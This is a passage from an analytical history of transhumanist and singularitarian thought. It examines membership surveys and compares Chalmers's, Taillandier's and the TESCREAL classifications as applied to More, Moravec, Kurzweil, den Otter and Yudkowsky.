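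Hughes's own position was more moderate than his rhetoric. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013), he accepted that rapid advances in AI, uploading and brain implants were plausible and that people should prepare for them. He and his allies now called themselves technoprogressives. Unlike singularitarians, who expected a sudden takeoff, they expected social effects to accumulate in ways that voters might control. Hughes asked whether technoprogressives were prepared to support international police action against unsafe AI, and whether an emergency off-switch for the internet would also help governments censor it.

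Hughes attributed the expectation of a sudden takeoff to "the millennialist belief system around the Singularity", a kind of explanation Yudkowsky had objected to in 2002. Hughes could instead have used the economic arguments for slow change made in 1998 by More and Hanson, neither of whom shared his politics. Those arguments do not depend on claims about anyone's religious impulses.

### How left-wing the transhumanists were

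Both sides of the political argument made claims about what most transhumanists believed. The best evidence comes from surveys of the World Transhumanist Association's members. Hughes published the political results of two of these surveys in *Politics of the WTA* (January 2006) to rebut an accusation that the Association was socialist. Respondents chose among more than twenty labels, which he grouped. The table shows totals calculated from his figures.

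| Group | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarians, including European liberals | 23% | 22% |
| Socialists, left anarchists and communists | 14% | 17% |
| Progressives, Greens, social democrats, US-style liberals and radicals | 21% | 21% |
| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Conservatives, Christian Democrats and far right | 4% | 2% |
| Advocates of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
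| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Hughes concluded that libertarians outnumbered socialists and that all the left-leaning groups together made up less than 40%. In 2012, arguing that the left had been pushed aside, he wrote that left-wingers had outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one in these surveys and a third one in 2007. Under the grouping above, the ratio was about 1.3 to one in 2003 and 1.6 to one in 2005. The 2005 ratio reaches two to one only if European liberals are not counted as libertarians. Hughes used the grouping that suited his argument each time, though neither summary is dishonest.

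The Amor Mundi blog post *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009) challenged Hughes from the left. The blogger had defended a version of basic income on a panel with Hughes in 2005 and despised the singularity at least as much as Hughes did, but objected that Hughes was crediting transhumanism with a policy that only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists supported. With more than a third of members on the left, "vanishingly small" may be an exaggeration, though the table does not settle this because it records labels rather than policies.

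The Association also used its surveys to decide what a transhumanist was. Hughes (2007) reports in *H+ and Religion* that more than 1,100 members answered surveys in 2004 and 2005, about 45% of them in the United States. One aim was to find ten statements that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists, and the statements with the most agreement became the test. This method was somewhat circular, because a different membership would have produced a different definition of transhumanism.

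### Coexistence and cataclysm

The Association released its third survey in January 2008. The critic Reynolds noted that 46% of respondents agreed that humans and posthumans "will be able to coexist in one society and polity". He inferred that a majority expected serious conflict between enhanced people and everyone else, and compared this to Annas's prediction of genetic genocide.

The inference does not follow, because the survey had no question about whether members predicted conflict. Some of the 54% who did not agree with the statement may have been unsure, and those who rejected it could have had several reasons. A follower of Moravec would say no because he expected posthumans to live in space under their own laws. Someone who expected everybody to eventually be enhanced might say no because there would be no ordinary humans left to coexist with. Another might expect humans and posthumans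 to share a planet peacefully but have separate governments.

Almost a third also expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds took this to mean that many members were happy to promote technologies whose results they thought would be negative. "Cataclysmic" does usually refer to something terrible, but a respondent who expected a sudden and wonderful singularity might have agreed because of "abrupt" and "worldwide". Those who did expect a disaster were not necessarily happy about it. Bostrom, one of the movement's leaders, spent much of his time on how to prevent one.

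A similar statement, with the date moved to 2050, appeared in the 2013 readers' survey of the IEET, the think tank Hughes and Bostrom founded. More than 400 people answered. Hughes reported that almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. Going by these rounded figures, almost nobody supported singularitarianism alone, which fits Worley's description of singularitarians as a subset of transhumanists, at least among people who read the IEET's website.

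Of those who supported singularitarianism, 52% expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31% of the others. The label was still a poor guide to the forecast. Nearly half the supporters did not expect such change by then, and if the two groups had been the same size, more than a third of the people who did expect it would not have been singularitarians. Hughes admitted that he was unsure what supporters meant by the singularity, and that supporting singularitarianism might not mean thinking the event would be good.

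The singularity also seems to have attracted both libertarians and revolutionary socialists, so it was probably not a distinctively libertarian or socialist idea. Hughes had long argued that it appealed especially to libertarians, but 58% of the radical leftists in the survey supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. He suggested that revolutionaries were also drawn to a sudden break leading to a new social order. In 2002 he had already compared the singularity to Marx's revolution, after which nobody could predict the form of society.

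### What the samples can show

Everyone in these surveys had chosen to join an organisation or read a website, and then chosen to answer. Their answers can show that a combination of views exists, and by 2013 they had shown that some socialists did not reject the singularity. But the surveys cannot reliably measure how common a view is. If a third of an association's members respond and 46% of the respondents agree with a statement, the share among all members could be anywhere from 15% to 82%, depending on what the rest think. The extremes are unlikely, but the survey does not rule them out.

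Comparisons within one survey are somewhat safer, because both groups came from the same readership. A gap of 21 percentage points in a sample of 400 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It could still be misleading if, for example, calmer singularitarians had stopped reading the website because it repeatedly compared them to religious fanatics. Comparisons between the 2008 and 2013 surveys are less reliable, because both the respondents and the date in the question were different. The results therefore cannot establish whether transhumanists were becoming more apocalyptic.

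Polling software sometimes produced misleading figures. The IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* at first reported that only 6% of respondents to a readers' poll thought a singularity "certain to occur before the middle of this century". It then explained that the software's percentages showed each statement's popularity relative to the others, so if every reader had agreed with every one of twenty statements, each would have scored 5%. The word "certain" would also have put off readers who thought the event only likely.

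A large number of responses does not establish whom a survey describes. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, summarised a poll of 49 questions that 818 people answered in nine days. He specified that he was describing the transhumanists who took part, but he also told readers that if they shared the typical wishes, such as needing less sleep, "you're H+". Someone could have wanted to need less sleep without ever having heard of the movement.

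When the IEET surveyed its readers again in 2017, the share who called themselves technoprogressives had risen from 46% to 54%. In *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, Hughes (2017) chose fourteen statements as a test for the label, and 90% of self-described technoprogressives agreed with at least ten. The statements cover government health insurance, the concentration of wealth, abortion, genetically modified crops, the right to enhance oneself and the loss of jobs to automation, but none mentions the singularity.

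## Later classifications, tested on the same people

Surveys record the labels people choose for themselves. Since 2010, philosophers, historians and critics have classified the same views from outside, but they disagree about the criteria. Some sort views by what becomes of humans, and others by who or what brings the change about, where the ideas came from, or what a person wants done about AI. Six cases show how much the choice of criterion matters: More, Moravec, Kurzweil, den Otter, Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky in 2025. Yudkowsky is listed twice because his views changed so much between those years.

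### Four ways of sorting

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, asked what place humans would have in a world with machines more intelligent than any human. He saw four options:

- Extinction: no humans are left.
- Isolation: humans carry on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world.
- Inferiority: humans share a world with the machines as lesser beings.
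- Integration: humans become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the upload.

He compared these mainly in terms of self-interest. He thought isolation would shut people off from progress elsewhere. He doubted that inferiority would work, because the machines would think enormously faster, and he thought it would make human lives less significant even if the machines valued human happiness above everything. He preferred integration because it would make humans and machines peers, though he expected that keeping up would eventually require giving up the biological brain.

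Chalmers's list divides coexistence into two options and leaves out replacement. He did recognize the case for replacement, since he allowed that the moral choice between enhancing humans and creating "an objectively better species" could go either way. But his options describe only what happens to humans, which is the same whether their successors are Moravec's mind children or a machine that makes paperclips.

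In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), the political theorist Apolline Taillandier studied mostly American writings since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. She sorted the posthuman futures in them into three types by what drives the change. In the Promethean future, individuals use technology to free themselves from every limit. In the spontaneous future, the change emerges from markets, which organise knowledge without a planner. In the scalar future, people add up everyone's interests over the long term and act on the total. She considers all three to be forms of liberalism.

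The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres classify these movements by historical descent. Torres writes in *TESCREAL* that the two argued in a 2024 paper that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) came out of a movement that began in the early 1990s. The acronym lists the movement's parts: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Ben Goertzel's programme of merging with technology and spreading into space. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

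In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres traces everything else on the list back to More's extropianism. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil took part in the extropian movement, and Yudkowsky later founded rationalism. On this account, effective altruism grew out of rationalism, and the two communities developed longtermism together. Goertzel worked at Yudkowsky's institute.

Torres has defined a "TESCREAList" in more than one way. Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, first defined one as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. The second definition is so loose that Chalmers might meet it, since he spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and recommended uploading. Torres now requires a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that people ought to create one or more posthuman species,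 but says that Gebru may interpret the term differently.

A list from 2025 sorts transhumanists by their stance on AI:

- The risks are low and the benefits large.
- The risks are high but worth taking.
- It is natural for machines to succeed humanity.
- People should develop the technology as fast as they can.
- People should slow or stop the development of advanced AI.

One person can hold several of these stances at once because they are about different questions. Two concern how large the risk is, one concerns whether succession is acceptable, and two concern what to do.

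### The six cases

Torres names More, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as part of the movement. Most of the other placements below are inferences from the definitions.

| | Option hoped for | Option expected | Posthuman future | TESCREAList? | Stance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Integration | Integration | Promethean or spontaneous | Yes | Low risk, large benefits |
| Moravec | Accepts extinction | Extinction, eventually | Spontaneous | Yes | Natural succession |
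| Kurzweil | Integration | Integration | Spontaneous, loosely | Yes | High risk, worth taking |
| Den Otter | Integration, for himself | Probably extinction | Promethean | Doubtful | Slow or stop |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Integration | Integration or extinction | Scalar, loosely | Yes | High risk, worth taking |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Integration, later | Extinction, if anyone builds it | Scalar | Yes | Slow or stop |

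Max More is hard to place in Taillandier's scheme. More's principles of Self-Transformation and Self-Direction are Promethean, but he expected superintelligences to change the world by joining the economy, which is closer to the spontaneous future. His classification depends on whether one asks how a person becomes posthuman or how society does. The classification of his stance on AI is also approximate, since he called runaway AI a serious concern.

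Moravec's forecast includes all four of Chalmers's options: integration for the emigrants, isolation from the wild machines and inferiority to the tame ones for those who stay on Earth, and eventually extinction. The table gives the final state of those who remain human. Moravec also fits awkwardly in a scheme based on descent, because *Mind Children* came out in 1988, the year *Extropy* first appeared, which makes him more an ancestor of the movement than a descendant. He still passes Torres's current test, because he thought people should give their machine successors every advantage.

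Kurzweil relies on long-run curves of technological progress. Nobody directs these curves, so the spontaneous future is the closest category, although they are not a market, an individual or a calculation of everyone's interests. His reputation as an optimist suggests that he thinks the risks are low, but the odds of survival that Joy attributed to him were only better than even, which allows for a large risk. Those odds covered other technologies as well as AI, so he may have thought the risk from AI alone was lower.

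Den Otter passes Torres's loose 2023 test because he was a transhumanist on the Extropians list. It is doubtful that he passes the current test. He wanted to become posthuman himself but would have held everybody else back until he could, which hardly amounts to believing that humanity ought to create a new species. Chalmers's options are also hard to apply to him, because they describe what happens to a collective "we". If den Otter had uploaded and the rest of humanity had not, he would have been integrated and they would have been inferior or dead.

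Yudkowsky in 2000 fits three of the five stances. "High risk, worth taking" describes him best, because his main argument was that waiting was more dangerous than building AI, but he also wanted AI built quickly and could in principle accept successors. He fits the scalar future only loosely, because he weighed the prospects of humanity as a whole but wanted the machine to find out what was objectively right, whatever people's interests were. His 2004 plan to extrapolate what everyone would want is a much better example of the scalar future.

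By 2025 Yudkowsky expected extinction only if somebody built a superintelligence, and he was working for a treaty to prevent that. Chalmers's options all assume that the machines exist, so none would apply if the treaty succeeded. The table's "later" relies on Torres, who reports that Yudkowsky still wants a superintelligence once people know how to give it their values.

### What each scheme hides

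Den Otter and Yudkowsky spent much of 1999 arguing about whether to build AI or upload people first. Chalmers's options don't distinguish their positions, since he wrote that humans could integrate either before or after anyone built a greater-than-human AI. But in the same paper, he put den Otter's route first and Yudkowsky's second. His maxims for handling the singularity begin with human-based AI, meaning enhanced or emulated people, if that is possible. If it isn't, the machines should have human-friendly values. Chalmers favored the human route because he thought that minds based on humans would share our basic values. Den Otter would not have given that reason, since he expected the uploads to be selfish. Chalmers also thought it was probably unrealistic to deter all other AI research while people tried the human route.

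Taillandier's scheme separates den Otter, who relied on self-transformation, from Yudkowsky, who relied on a project for everyone. But its category of the spontaneous future is little guide to whether humans survive, because it groups More's hopeful forecast with Moravec's, in which the same market competition leaves no humans. Hanson, whose uploads multiply because lenders find it profitable, would be an even clearer example of this category than either, and he expected humans with property to do well.

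Only the stances on AI clearly show Yudkowsky's reversal. They group his later views with den Otter's. This fits the policy they share but not their motives, since den Otter wanted time to get ahead of everyone else and Yudkowsky wants to keep everyone alive.

Another of Taillandier's essays, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, distinguishes stories of revolutionary change, of gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and of reducing existential risk to preserve intelligence and civilisation. This classification also captures part of Yudkowsky's change, his move from the revolutionary story to the one about reducing risk.

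A distinction that Chalmers drew from the history of philosophy is more useful than any of these schemes for explaining why Yudkowsky moved. On David Hume's view, a mind can have any values, however rational it is. On Immanuel Kant's view, reason favours some values over others, so an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it. Yudkowsky was close to Kant when he believed that intelligence was the essence of morality, and he had moved to Hume's side by the time he concluded that almost any superintelligence people might build would kill them. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and he pointed out that even if Kant was right about reason, a mind could be intelligent without being rational.

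### Whether the quarrel over building AI is a small difference

The TESCREAL scheme puts at least five of the six cases in one group. Critics object that this treats "doomers", who want to stop AI because they believe it threatens everyone's life, as allies of accelerationists, who want to build it as quickly as possible.

Torres had considered this by 2023, when Truthdig described doomers, accelerationists and moderates as positions within one worldview. Torres answers more fully in the later essay, which compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, a leading accelerationist. Both want posthumans to spread through the universe. The only significant difference Torres finds is that Yudkowsky wants the superintelligence to adopt human values, so that people like him survive to enjoy its utopia. Torres calls their hostility to each other "the narcissism of small differences" and imagines a map of ideologies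 on a wall, six feet by four. Up close, the seven ideologies are in different places, but from across the room they seem to merge. Gebru and Torres are on the same map, more than five feet away from the seven.

The table partly supports this answer. Five of the six hoped for integration, and their expectations differ much more than their hopes. The grouping also helps predict how people would react to new evidence. If somebody proved that a superintelligence would be kind, Yudkowsky would probably want to build it, while Torres would still object to a posthuman future. Knowing this shared background also helps an outsider follow the debate. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* calls an understanding of TESCREAL essential to a debate that otherwise seems "esoteric, if not entirely insane".

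But the one difference Torres allows is whether people now alive survive, and most of those people would consider that important. It also determines what someone wants governments to do. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that Torres too supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. In a vote on whether to halt that research next year, Torres and Yudkowsky would vote yes and Verdon would vote no. The map shows how far apart people's ideals are, and a map of the policies they support would look very different.

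Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, share assumptions, such as that minds descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres replies that the seven communities are distinct and that some effective altruists do not count as TESCREALists. This answers the objection to the definition, but Torres also writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader of the essay guessed that the true figure was 5–10% of adults there, but neither Torres nor the reader offered a survey.

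Torres argues that longtermism makes people fear extinction because it would prevent trillions of future lives. Brennan answers that anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years has reason to worry, whatever their philosophy. Den Otter, for example, feared AI as much as anybody on the Extropians list, and he was concerned for his own life.

Brennan also uses "singularitarianism" loosely, for the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term, which would make even Bill Joy a singularitarian.

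Torres illustrates the worldview with a party in Silicon Valley, with guests based on real people. Some of them want to upload, some want machines to replace humanity, some expect to merge with machines, and one wants to let unenhanced people live in peace. Torres uses the scene to show how much the guests agree on, but describing their disagreements requires the distinctions between outcomes that Chalmers and others had already drawn.

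### What follows from ancestry

Gebru and Torres trace the ideology further back than the extropians. They argue in their abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that much of the motive for building AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". There is a real connection through Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

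Transhumanism has other ancestors, however. Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, begin their history of it with J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, two scientists in interwar Britain who hoped to combine the transformation of humanity with socialism. Haldane wanted a limited form of eugenics but accused mainstream eugenicists of using obsolete biology to justify inequality. If descent from Haldane made More a eugenicist, it would also make him a socialist. Torres also argues, without relying on ancestry, that eugenicists wanted to perfect the species and transhumanists want to go beyond it. That argument has to be judged by what transhumanists propose now, including whether they would leave the choice to each person, as Bostrom insisted.

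Bell and Taillandier call transhumanism an "ideological constellation", a group of views with common themes and serious political disagreements. They contrast More's libertarian rejection of state sovereignty with Bostrom's support for governing technology globally. One common theme they identify is that most transhumanists expect more from re-engineering human nature than from designing better institutions. This describes More and den Otter well, but no longer describes Yudkowsky, who now puts his hopes for human survival in a treaty between governments.
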